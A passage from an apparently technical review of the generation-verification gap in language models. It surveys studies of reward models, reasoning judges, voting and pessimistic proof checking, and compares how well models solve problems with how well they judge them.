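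The two roles used similar amounts of compute per attempt. Neither used written reasoning, and scoring an order takes about as many tokens as writing one, although scoring also requires a pass through the original model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a gap can remain when both roles get equal compute. But the training rewarded the model for ranking orders, and a solver trained to search and allowed to write out its attempts might have found some cycles. The size of the gap also depends on how close the incorrect orders were to being cycles.

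### Simpler verifiers in reinforcement learning

Swamy and colleagues use the generation-verification gap to explain a puzzle about training. Developers can train a language model directly on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, or they can first train a reward model on the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. The second method usually works better, even though the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do.

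Under idealized conditions, the two routes give the same result. Swamy and colleagues prove this for exact optimization with no penalty for moving away from the original model, provided the language model and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions. A second theorem allows the penalty but assumes that training can reach the best possible language models. In their experiments with Pythia models summarizing text, however, the route through a reward model did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points in comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

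Their explanation is that a good reward function is simpler than a good generator, and that training can find simpler functions with less data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only generators that are optimal for some simple reward. A third theorem shows that the two-stage route gives the same result as direct training restricted to those generators, if reinforcement learning reaches the ideal generator for the learned reward and the reward implied by the best restricted generator is simple. The theorem doesn't prove that rewards are simpler than generators. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the NP argument can't establish this either, because the standard way of inferring data requirements from complexity often fails for neural networks. It would also predict equal requirements here, since both models are drawn from equally large sets of functions.

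They tested the explanation on two tasks with little or no gap. In one, the models wrote summaries of only two words, and the advantage of reinforcement learning fell to about 1 point. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person, and the advantage disappeared. A verifier for that score needs the person's summary, and a generator that had it could copy it. Both results fit the explanation, though two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve.

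Another finding by Swamy and colleagues is weaker evidence. Implicit reward models, which score responses through token probabilities, predicted preferences less accurately than explicit ones. Swamy and colleagues attribute this deficit to the difficulty of learning what amounts to a generator, while Razin and colleagues attribute it to excessive dependence on particular words. When Razin and colleagues reworded responses that expressed agreement or disagreement, accuracy stayed at 100 percent for explicit reward models but fell to about 2 percent for implicit ones. After training on general chat, however, implicit reward models were more accurate on one set of mathematics problems, at 74 percent compared with 51 percent for explicit ones. This reversal would be surprising if the difficulty of learning to generate caused the deficit.

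Verification can also help in training even when it is no easier to learn than generation. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model that may use at most *H* output tokens per problem. A verifier-free method copies *n* correct solutions from an expert. A verifier-based method draws *n* solutions from the original model and learns from marks showing whether and when each one reached the answer. The reward is zero until the correct answer appears and one for every token after that, so with a limit of 10,000 tokens, a model that succeeds after 3,000 earns about 7,000.

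Their theorem assumes that the expert stays close to the original model, and that the original model's solutions vary so much in how quickly they succeed that the spread grows in proportion to *H*. It also assumes that the original model has at least a constant chance of doing clearly better than its own average, and that *n* grows at least as fast as *H*. Under these conditions, every verifier-free method falls short of the expert in the worst case by an amount on the order of *H*/√*n*, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most the order of *H*/*n*. If *n* and *H* are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. When *n* and *H* grow together, the guaranteed difference grows as √*H* but the maximum reward grows as *H*, so the difference becomes a smaller share of the maximum reward.

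The theorem compares two sources of training information under the same limits on data and output. It doesn't compare generation with verification, and Setlur and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that verification is easier to learn.

In tests on competition mathematics with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, best-of-N with a trained verifier needed about an eighth as many output tokens as a verifier-free method, which trained the model on sequences of wrong attempts followed by a right one. This count excludes the verifier's reading of each solution. The theorem also requires the original model's solutions to vary in how quickly they succeed, and on problems where they varied little, the verifier-free method was more accurate.

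## Studies that give only the judge more reasoning, samples or tools

Many studies of judging fix a set of solutions and vary only the reasoning, samples or tools the judge may use. The difference between two judges' scores therefore measures what the extra help added. The solver gets nothing extra, and several of these studies have no solver's score. The differences, some of which exceed 30 points, show how large a generation-verification gap an experimenter could create by helping only the judge.

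### Written reasoning

In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained verifiers to predict the next token, as language models ordinarily are. In the simplest version, the training text consists of a problem, a solution, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the right reply. The verifier's score for a new solution is the probability it gives to "Yes". In the version with reasoning, a written check comes between the solution and the question, so the model learns to write one. Training the verifier to produce correct solutions as well improved its verdicts, although too much of this training made them worse.

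For grade-school mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks, or rationales, and the researchers kept those that ended in the right verdict. But a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so many poor rationales survived this filter. Gemini wrote better ones when its prompt also contained a solution with the right final answer. The trained verifier doesn't see this reference solution. It writes *K* rationales for each candidate and averages the resulting probabilities:

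score = [P(Yes | rationale 1) + … + P(Yes | rationale *K*)] / *K*

Each probability also depends on the problem and the candidate solution, and *K* is usually 32.

In one example, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, which costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20 percent discount for buying both. The candidate solution includes only one of the two discounted services and gives his savings as $42, when the right answer is $34. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier's average score across its rationales was 0.0015. In its rationale, the generative verifier works out what each step should have produced and compares the result with the candidate's step, so it does much of the solving itself.

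The generator in these experiments wrote each candidate once, with a chain of thought, and every verifier chose from the same candidates. The researchers report a rise from 73 to 93.4 percent on GSM8K, but the 73 percent is the accuracy of a single attempt, so the rise includes the benefit of having many attempts. Their results on mathematics subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, separate the two effects:

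| Subject | Single attempt | Best candidate by discriminative verifier | Best candidate by generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, 12.1 of the 15.6 points came from choosing among several candidates without written reasoning, and the other 3.5 came from switching to a generative verifier. In elementary mathematics, the switch added only half a point. Inference compute may not explain all of the gain from switching, because the two kinds of verifier were also trained on different data. Gemini 1.0 Pro, used as a judge without special training, did worse than the smaller trained verifiers, even though it also wrote 32 rationales per solution.

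The advantage looks larger on harder problems. On competition mathematics, the generative verifier needed only five candidates to match the discriminative verifier's best choice among 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. But it generates 32 rationales for each candidate, or 160 in total, while the discriminative verifier generates none. Counting only candidates therefore leaves out most of the text. Singhi and colleagues later counted the verification text too when they compared generative verification with voting over answers.

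Some later models can run with reasoning on or off without retraining. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. Each model picked the better of two ready-made responses to an instruction. The pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, and each was shown in both orders. Because the responses were ready-made, the experiment had no generator whose compute could be matched to the judge's.

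In the benchmark's Reasoning category, the thinking and non-thinking judges were both right on 79.85 percent of items. Only the thinking judge was right on 16.58 percent, and only the non-thinking judge on 1.72 percent. These shares imply accuracies of 96.4 percent with thinking and 81.6 percent without. Jayarao and colleagues don't say which model the shares come from, but their main results for the 4-billion-parameter model are similar, at 96.1 and 77.1 percent.

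Random guessing picks the better of two responses half the time, so the correction for yes/no verdicts also applies here. It turns 77.1 percent into a score of 54 and 96.1 percent into 92. Turning on thinking for the judge alone would therefore add 38 points to any measured gap between this judge and a solver without thinking.

The thinking judge used 2.45 times as many operations as the non-thinking one, but the amount of compute doesn't explain its gain in accuracy. Combining several samples from the non-thinking judge tripled its compute and raised its accuracy only from 77.1 to 77.8 percent. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt took 8.7 times the compute and raised accuracy to 79.2 percent. Two roles with equal compute budgets could therefore still be far from equally equipped if only one is allowed to reason.

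Thinking helped less on tasks that needed little calculation. In ordinary chat, it raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by one point. On safety questions, a rubric listing what a good refusal contains reached 95.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for thinking. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored slightly below chance on safety in both modes.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) compares thinking with an even faster kind of judge, a decision model, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of options in a single pass and writes no text. Subramanian ran one such model, Kev-4B, and Qwen3.5-4B, a language model of the same size, on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, where the judge has to identify the correct response. The median judgment took 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B and 117 seconds for Qwen with thinking, about 170 times as long.

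| Judge | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B with a checklist | 68.3% | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | 65.6% | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, up to 4,000 thinking tokens | 84.0% | 68 |

Qwen without thinking did no better than Kev-4B, so Subramanian attributes the small decision model's deficit to its lack of reasoning rather than its size. The exact numbers are less certain because Subramanian measured the times on a shared laptop, tested the thinking judge in only one order of the responses, and cut its thinking short to get between 26 and 63 percent of its verdicts, depending on the benchmark. As in the RewardBench experiment, the responses were ready-made, so nobody knows how well Qwen would have solved the same problems with 4,000 thinking tokens.

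### Voting over verdicts

A judge can also give several verdicts on the same solution and take the most common one. If each verdict is independent and has a 70 percent chance of being right, a majority of seven is right 87 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, the majority is right only 29 percent of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors, in which the judge departs from its usual verdict on a solution, but not systematic errors, in which the usual verdict is wrong. With enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of solutions that the judge gets right more often than not.

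Errors can also come from something all the votes share. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, models nine voters who each normally have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. In 10 percent of cases, however, they all rely on the same flawed evidence, and each has an 80 percent chance of being wrong. If the votes are otherwise independent, a single vote is wrong in 26 percent of cases and the majority in 11.6 percent. The flawed evidence accounts for 9.8 of those 11.6 points. Adding voters would not help with these cases, so the error rate could never fall below 10 percent.

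Krishnamaneni then adds a verifier that is wrong only 2 percent of the time, with or without flawed evidence, but can check only some of the cases. Checking the closest votes reduces the error rate to 7.93 percent, compared with 9.06 percent for the same number of random checks. But if the flawed evidence misleads each voter 90 percent of the time, random checks do better, with an error rate of 9.41 percent compared with 9.98 percent for checking the closest votes. The voters then agree so strongly on wrong answers that a close vote is no longer a good sign of an error. The verifier helps in this model because the flawed evidence does not affect it, but such evidence might affect another call to the same language model.

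The largest reported failure of voting comes from a study of school algebra. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked models to check worked solutions of linear equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5. A typical solution begins by subtracting 2*x* from both sides. An unusual but valid one begins by doubling both sides to get 8*x* + 14 = 4*x* − 10. Both end at *x* = −6. A program wrote all the solutions, some of which contained errors, so this study too did not use a model as the generator. The judges had to decide whether the final answer was correct, whether every step was valid, and which step was the first to go wrong.

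With a single verdict, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly in 97.69 percent of typical solutions and 76.30 percent of unusual ones. With a majority vote of seven verdicts, its accuracy on unusual solutions fell to 32.04 percent. Qwen3-14B's fell from 71.67 to 34.35 percent and Phi-4-Reasoning's from 67.87 to 25.00 percent. Mazdarani and Toxtli attribute these drops to systematic error. The models seem to treat unfamiliar steps as mistakes, and GPT-OSS 20B's single verdicts rejected 76 percent of the solutions that were unusual but entirely valid. Voting reinforces a wrong rule that a model applies consistently.

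But voting alone can't have caused a fall of this size. The single verdicts were deterministic, while the seven votes were sampled randomly at a low temperature of 0.3. If the sampled verdicts had also been right 76.3 percent of the time on average, the majority would have been right on at least 70 percent of the solutions. That worst case occurs when the judge is right 29 percent of the time on a third of the solutions and always right on the others. Since the majority was right only 32 percent of the time, the individual sampled verdicts can have been right at most about 46 percent of the time. At least 30 of the 44 points must therefore come from a difference between the deterministic and the sampled verdicts.

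The votes also contradict each other. On valid but unusual solutions, the majority reported no wrong step in 95.83 percent of cases but called the solution valid in only 18.61 percent. A judge that consistently applied a mistaken rule would be unlikely to contradict itself this way. The output format or some other difference between the two runs may have contributed. The experiment gives good reason to test voting before relying on it, but it doesn't show how much harm voting itself does.

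Voting can also work well in the same task. Mazdarani and Toxtli trained Qwen3-14B on typical and unusual solutions, then tested whether it could identify the first wrong step or correctly report that there was none. On the unusual solutions, the trained model's single verdicts were right 44.91 percent of the time, and a vote was right 81.67 percent of the time. The same change in sampling affects this comparison. Mazdarani and Toxtli take the result to mean that the trained model had learned a better rule, so its remaining errors were mostly random and voting could remove them.

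### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

In long proofs, the judge's main difficulty is finding the error at all. Suppose each check finds the error in a flawed proof 30 percent of the time, and reports an error in a correct proof 2 percent of the time. With seven independent checks, two ways of combining them give opposite results:

| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
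|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 98% | 64% |
| Majority of seven | 13% | 100% | 56% |
| Reject if any of seven finds an error | 92% | 87% | 89% |

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof as soon as one check finds a flaw, whereas a majority vote ignores an error that only a few checks find. When they increased the number of checks on 300 proofs of olympiad problems, the score improved steadily under the pessimistic rule but hardly changed under majority voting.

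They also found that a "progressive" method works better than repeatedly checking the whole proof. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to three rounds, a proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, this method rejected 84.2 percent of the flawed proofs and accepted 85.7 percent of the correct ones. A single check accepted 92.3 percent of the correct ones, and its reported overall score implies that it rejected about 68 percent of the flawed ones. The progressive method raised the chance-corrected score from about 60 to 70.

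The pessimistic rule also wrongly rejects more proofs, though how many more is hard to measure. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but the benchmark listed as correct. In ten of them the judge had found a critical error that the annotators missed, in six it had found a minor one, and in four its objection made no sense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 objections made no sense. The pessimistic rule therefore suits a judge that rarely reports errors that don't exist, since each additional check gives a weak judge another chance to report one.

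The rule must also distinguish a rejection from a missing verdict. The proof-search system in *Viva La Vida* (2026) accepted a proof only if every verifier approved it, and it counted timeouts and unreadable replies as rejections. In 10 of 12 verification rounds, a technical failure made acceptance impossible before any verifier assessed the mathematics. Each precaution is reasonable on its own, but together they made the combined verifier reject almost every time.

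Most of the experiments by Huang and colleagues used proofs that others had generated, but in one, Gemini 3 Pro had to solve the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Answering directly, it scored 13 of 42 points with the equivalent of 129,000 output tokens. When it revised its proofs after pessimistic checks, it scored 17 points with 12 full checks per round (1,310,000 tokens) and 22 points with the progressive method (985,000 tokens). The progressive method clearly beats repeated full checks here, since it scored higher with fewer tokens. The comparison with direct answers is less informative, because direct answering used about an eighth as many tokens as the progressive method and allowed no revision.

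### Proposing errors and then confirming them

If an expert must review every proof that a verifier accepts, wrongly accepted proofs waste the expert's time and wrongly rejected ones may lead to a missed discovery. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of invalid solutions that a verifier rejects when it rejects at most a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5 percent.

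The pessimistic rule has difficulty meeting this limit. With 16 independent checks and a false alarm rate of 2 percent per check, it would reject 28 percent of valid solutions. To stay within 5 percent, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.3 percent per check. In tests by Nie and colleagues with 16 checks, the rule exceeded the 5 percent limit on two of three benchmarks with both judge models, and so scored zero. These results don't contradict the good results of Huang and colleagues, whose measure allows a verifier to reject more valid solutions in exchange for detecting more errors.

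Nie and colleagues' own system, OSVerify, has a proposer and a validator. The proposer reads the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists possible errors. The validator checks each proposed error against the full solution 16 times, each time deciding whether it is not a real error, a minor one, or one serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any proposed error receives, and the system rejects the solution if the score exceeds a threshold. Repeated sampling therefore filters out false alarms, while the search for errors uses separate compute. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, co-author Liu (2026) compares the procedure to a human referee who first suspects a step and then checks whether the error is real and fatal.

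The next table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected in each setup while rejecting at most 5 percent of valid ones. A zero means the method could stay within that limit only by accepting every solution.

| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
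| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The first two benchmarks contain competition problems, and the third contains research problems. If 1 percent of solutions like those in Putnam100 are valid and the verifier rejects 5 percent of the valid ones, an expert would have to review about 65 solutions for every valid one that the verifier accepts when it uses voting. The number falls to 32 with OSVerify and 12 with OSVerify and the trained validator.

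The methods in the table don't use equal compute. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 input and output tokens per solution, roughly half of them for the validator. Nie and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at matched token budgets, counting input and output in every stage. At about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4 percent of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2 percent, and OSVerify with the trained validator 94.8 percent. OSVerify did at least as well as voting at every budget they show. Voting stopped improving because more votes only better estimate how often the judge rejects each solution. If the judge rejects some valid solutions as often as invalid ones, no threshold can separate them.

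The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. According to Liu, Putnam100 has 50 valid solutions, Hard2Verify 37 and FirstProof-Eval 35, so the 5 percent limit allows two wrong rejections in the first benchmark and one in each of the others. A few unusual solutions could therefore move the thresholds considerably. Nie and colleagues also used the test data to choose the thresholds and the best settings at each budget, which may favor OSVerify because it has more settings to choose from. Putnam100's valid solutions are official ones and its invalid ones come from language models, so a validator trained on similar data might partly learn to recognize the style. Its gain was much smaller on FirstProof-Eval, whose problems it had not seen in training.

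A case from number theory suggests that repeated checks can miss the same error. Liu reports that 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a system with GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a proof about the Manin constant, while OSVerify, using GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. This is more an illustration of the method than a test of it, because it is a single case with no matched budget and Liu is also a co-author of the proof.

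In OSVerify, a proposer looks for errors and a validator checks them. Nie and colleagues suggest that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one, just as checking a solution is said to be easier than producing it. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random bad item above a random good one) of 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. This fits their hypothesis, but the validator starts with the result of the proposer's search. Part of the difference may therefore come from compute the proposer has already used, as a judge may benefit from the solver's compute.

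This study compares two ways of judging at matched budgets, with no solver in the comparison. Frontier models produced the invalid solutions in Putnam100. The judge was deliberately a weaker model, and Nie and colleagues don't report how well it solves the problems itself. The study gives good evidence that a fixed amount of judging compute works better when part of it is used to search for specific errors.

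### Reference answers and tools

An experimenter can also give the judge information that the solver lacks. In one of Subramanian's experiments, GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each problem, and the decision models only had to check whether a response agreed with it. Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 68.3 to 88.0 percent. Eleven of 14 decision models scored between 90.3 and 93.4 percent, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it judged with reasoning (93.1 percent).

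When GPT-5.6 gives the judge a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to solve the problem, and its accuracy depends mostly on whether the reference is right. This can be much cheaper, because GPT-5.6 solves the problem only once. Choosing the best of 16 responses cost $0.0051 with one reference and 16 verdicts from a decision model called Jev, compared with $0.0827 when GPT-5.6 judged with reasoning. But the judge's score then reflects a larger model's ability to solve the problem, so it can't be used to determine whether judging is easier than solving.

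Jayarao and colleagues found a similar benefit. Adding a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the non-thinking 4-billion-parameter judge's score in the Reasoning category from 77.1 to 85.7 percent. They report that this took 1.55 times the original compute, but that figure seems to exclude the compute Sonnet used to generate the answer.

An answer key is an extreme example of extra help given only to the judge. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* studies systems in which the verifier compares the answer with a key or runs hidden tests on a program. It treats these checks as resource-intensive and uses a score that needs fewer resources to choose which candidates to check. Such a verifier may make almost no mistakes, but a solver with the same key could copy the answer.

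Giving only the judge a search engine or another tool causes the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose the question is what year a little-known bridge opened. A judge with a search engine can look up the year and compare it with the proposed answer, but a solver with the same search engine could look it up and give it as the answer. If only the judge can search, the measured gap includes the benefit of searching. The same applies to systems such as CRITIC, which Nie and colleagues describe as revising a model's output with critiques that draw on feedback from tools. An improvement over the first output could come from the critique, the tools, or the second attempt. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to let the solver use the tools from the start.

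Zeng and colleagues gave the generator and the judge the same kind of tool in their web search experiments. Checking took far fewer tool calls than answering on BrowseComp, but hardly fewer on GAIA. These counts are better evidence of how hard answering and checking are than any score from a judge that could search when the generator could not.

### What improvements to the judge can show

A study that changes only the judge measures how much the judge's verification score changes. This is enough to choose between two judges and to see which kinds of help are worth using. We also need the solving rate under the same conditions to tell whether judging is easier than solving. The same kinds of help often raise that rate too, as voting over answers did for PaLM-540B.

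In Subramanian's experiment, thinking raised Qwen3.5-4B's score as a judge by 37 points, from 31 to 68. Whether it also widened the gap between judging and solving depends on how much it would raise the same model's solving rate on the underlying problems, which he didn't test. If 4,000 thinking tokens raised that rate by 20 points, the gap would widen by 17 points, but if they raised it by 50, the gap would narrow by 13.

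Unequal compute could still provide evidence that judging is easier if the solver had more of it, for example if a judge that wrote no reasoning scored higher than a solver that used thousands of thinking tokens. Subramanian's fast decision models are natural candidates for such a test, since the best of them scored 84.6 percent on JudgeBench without writing anything, or 69 after correcting for chance. The test would need a solver's score on the same problems, and its result would depend on how convincing the wrong responses were.

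## Studies in which one model reasons both to solve and to judge

A few studies test the same models as solvers and judges, allow written reasoning in both roles, and report both a solving rate and a judging score. They come closer to a fair per-call comparison than studies that help only the judge. But prompts and token limits can still lead a model to write much more in one role than in the other. The studies also define the gap between solving and judging differently, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

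### Filtering a model's own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, drew 128 responses to each question and had the same model judge every response once. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the responses that pass the judge minus the accuracy of all the responses. If a share *p* of the responses to a question are correct, this works out as:

gap = *p*(1 − *p*) × (TPR − FPR) / share of responses accepted

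The difference TPR − FPR is the chance-corrected verification score, so a judge that guesses gets a gap of zero and any judge that does better than guessing gets a positive one. A positive gap means that the judge's verdicts contain some information about which responses are right, but not that the model judges better than it solves. The measure has an advantage over a comparison of two overall scores, because questions on which all 128 responses are right, or all are wrong, add nothing to the gap, so a mixture of easy and hard questions can't create one by itself.

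The study covers 21 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, on GSM8K. The judge either gave a one-token verdict, scored by how probable the model found "Correct" compared with "Incorrect", or wrote a short justification first. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Solves | Gap with one-token verdict | Gap with written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −2.0 | +1.8 |
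| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | +4.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.9 | +3.3 |

The one-token verdict gave the larger gap for 17 of the 21 models, but the two methods kept different shares of the responses, so this result doesn't establish that reasoning made the judges worse. The one-token method in the table kept the 30 percent of responses with the highest scores for each question, while the written method kept every response the judge called correct. For a judge of a given quality, the formula gives a larger gap when fewer responses pass. When Song and colleagues kept every response whose probability of "Correct" was at least 0.8, the one-token verdict gave the larger gap for only 6 of the 21 models. They conclude that written verdicts are more reliable, because these gave a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model.

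The solver and the judge each had a limit of 512 tokens, but the judge probably wrote less because its prompt told it to justify its verdict in at most 50 words. The solver had no such instruction. Longer verdicts might have given larger gaps. Collecting more verdicts per response probably would not have widened the gaps, at least for the larger models, because in a small test with 64 verdicts per response these models nearly always gave the same verdict on a given response.

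Song and colleagues also divide each question's gap by the room for improvement, 1 − *p*. With some kinds of verdict, this relative gap rises steadily with the model's pretraining compute. Part of that rise could occur even if judging never improved. For example, if a judge accepts 90 percent of correct responses and 70 percent of incorrect ones, the relative gap is 8 percent when the solver is right 30 percent of the time and 17 percent when it is right 70 percent of the time. In practice, a better solver's mistakes are also harder to detect, which tends to lower the relative gap. When Song and colleagues held the judge fixed and varied the solver, the absolute gap fell as the solver got stronger.

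They found almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5 percent correctly, and filtering changed this by less than 0.3 points. They argue that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking adds little. This is plausible, but they tried only one-token verdicts on this task. The measure also covers only choices among answers to the same question, so the gap could be zero even if a model's verdicts predicted which questions it tends to get right.

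On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, only some of the largest models became substantially more accurate when they filtered their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and 25.8 percent of the solutions it accepted were correct. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1 percent and gained nothing from filtering. The result for small models shows that a simple checking procedure doesn't help a model that can't carry it out reliably.

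The 17-point gap on Sudoku is harder to interpret because the prompts seem to favor the judge. The worked example in the solver's prompt fills the grid in six sentences, with little explanation of how to find each number. The one in the judge's prompt goes through 19 checks, one for each given number, row, column and quadrant. A judge that imitates its example will write much more than a solver that imitates its own. Some of the gap could therefore come from the judge's longer and more systematic reasoning, and a solver's example that tried candidates cell by cell might have raised the solving rate.

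### Misjudging problems that a model can solve

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, gave 12 models questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA to solve, then showed them two ready-made responses to each question, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. Their "solve-to-judge gap" is the share of a model's correctly solved problems on which it then picked the wrong response. They report gaps of 14.9 to 35.2 percent, but the averages in their detailed results range from 13.9 to 37.3 percent.

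A guess between two responses is right half the time, so these failure rates understate how often a judge doesn't recognize the right response. If a judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognize the right response, then failing on 14.9 percent of the problems it had solved means it guessed on about 30 percent of them, and failing on 35.2 percent means it guessed on about 70 percent.

Guessing also affects the comparison of overall scores. MATH is the simplest case, because its open-ended answers leave the solver little chance of guessing right:

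| Model | Solves | Picks the right response | Chance-corrected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% | 66.8% | 34 | −32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 74.8% | 73.0% | 46 | −29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.1% | 83.2% | 66 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 91.2% | 93.2% | 86 | −5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 87.5% | 94.3% | 89 | +1 |

Every model seems about equally good at solving and judging, or slightly better at one of them, until the correction is applied. The first three then judge far worse than they solve, and only the last, which had extra training as a judge, does equally well at both.

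Equal compute might have reduced these deficits. The judging prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct includes instructions to begin by comparing the responses and to "provide a short explanation". The prompt for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has no such instructions. Sun and colleagues did not match the lengths of solutions and verdicts, so the first row of the table could partly reflect a judge that wrote too little.

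A model that solves a problem once may also fail on another attempt. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It judges by solving the problem again, and guesses if its new answer matches neither response. It will then pick the wrong response 15 percent of the time, even when its first attempt succeeded. This roughly matches the lowest failure rates in the study. Higher rates would require another cause, or many problems that the model had solved by luck. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could count how often a second attempt fails on problems that the model solved the first time.

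### Evidence that judges solve the problem again

When Sun and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's judging accuracy on MATH rose from 66.8 to 94.1 percent. With the correct answer, accuracy averaged over the three sets of questions was between 92.6 and 96.5 percent for models with 32 billion parameters and between 82.6 and 91.5 percent for those with 7 billion. Models whose accuracy had differed widely became much closer. This suggests that most of a judge's difficulty is in finding the correct answer, which is the solver's job, and that comparing the responses with it is relatively easy.

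But a true answer would help almost any judge, including one that never tries to solve the problem. Better evidence comes from comparing a model's judgments on the problems it solved with those on the problems it did not. The published figures imply the second number. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 71.7 percent of the GPQA questions, picked the right response for 75.5 percent of those, and was right on 66.0 percent of all pairs. If these figures come from the same runs, its accuracy on the unsolved questions was:

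(66.0 − 0.717 × 75.5) / 0.283 = 42 percent

The same calculation for two models and all three sets of questions gives:

| | Accuracy on solved problems | Accuracy on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, MMLU-Pro | 83% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GPQA | 76% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, MATH | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 66% | 57% |
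| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 66% | 68% |

On the two multiple-choice sets, the DeepSeek model's judgments depend heavily on whether it can solve the question. On GPQA questions it failed to solve, it judged with 42 percent accuracy, which is worse than guessing, as we would expect if it often reached the same wrong answer as the wrong response. MATH doesn't fit this pattern, but the model failed to solve only about 9 percent of those problems, and some of the failures could be unlucky attempts or correct answers whose format the grader did not recognize.

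Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's judgments depend much less on whether it solved the problem. It may not be solving problems while it judges, perhaps because its prompt asks for a short comparison. One problem states that the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1 and asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on *y* = *f*(*x*). Substituting gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2 and the sum is 8 + 2 = 10. The model solved this problem correctly, but when judging, it preferred a response that had halved the first coordinate to get (2, 2) and criticized the response containing the derivation it had produced as a solver.

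Sun and colleagues then trained this model to write its own solution before judging, with half of the reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. Its failure rate on problems it could solve fell from 37.3 to 21.1 percent, compared with a fall to 30.4 percent when only verdicts were rewarded. When only solutions were rewarded, the rate rose to 44.5 percent, so the model also had to learn to use its solution when choosing between the responses. The new prompt asks for a full solution, which probably also makes verdicts longer, so some of the gain over the untrained model may come from extra compute.

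*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate better answers did not reliably bring a corresponding improvement in judging its own answers, even on the same task. Training it only to judge its own answers did improve its solving, to about the level that training on solving reached and with much shorter reasoning. The two abilities therefore overlap, but judging also includes something that practice at solving doesn't teach, since a judge that only solved problems again would improve whenever the solver did.

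### Checking the steps of olympiad proofs

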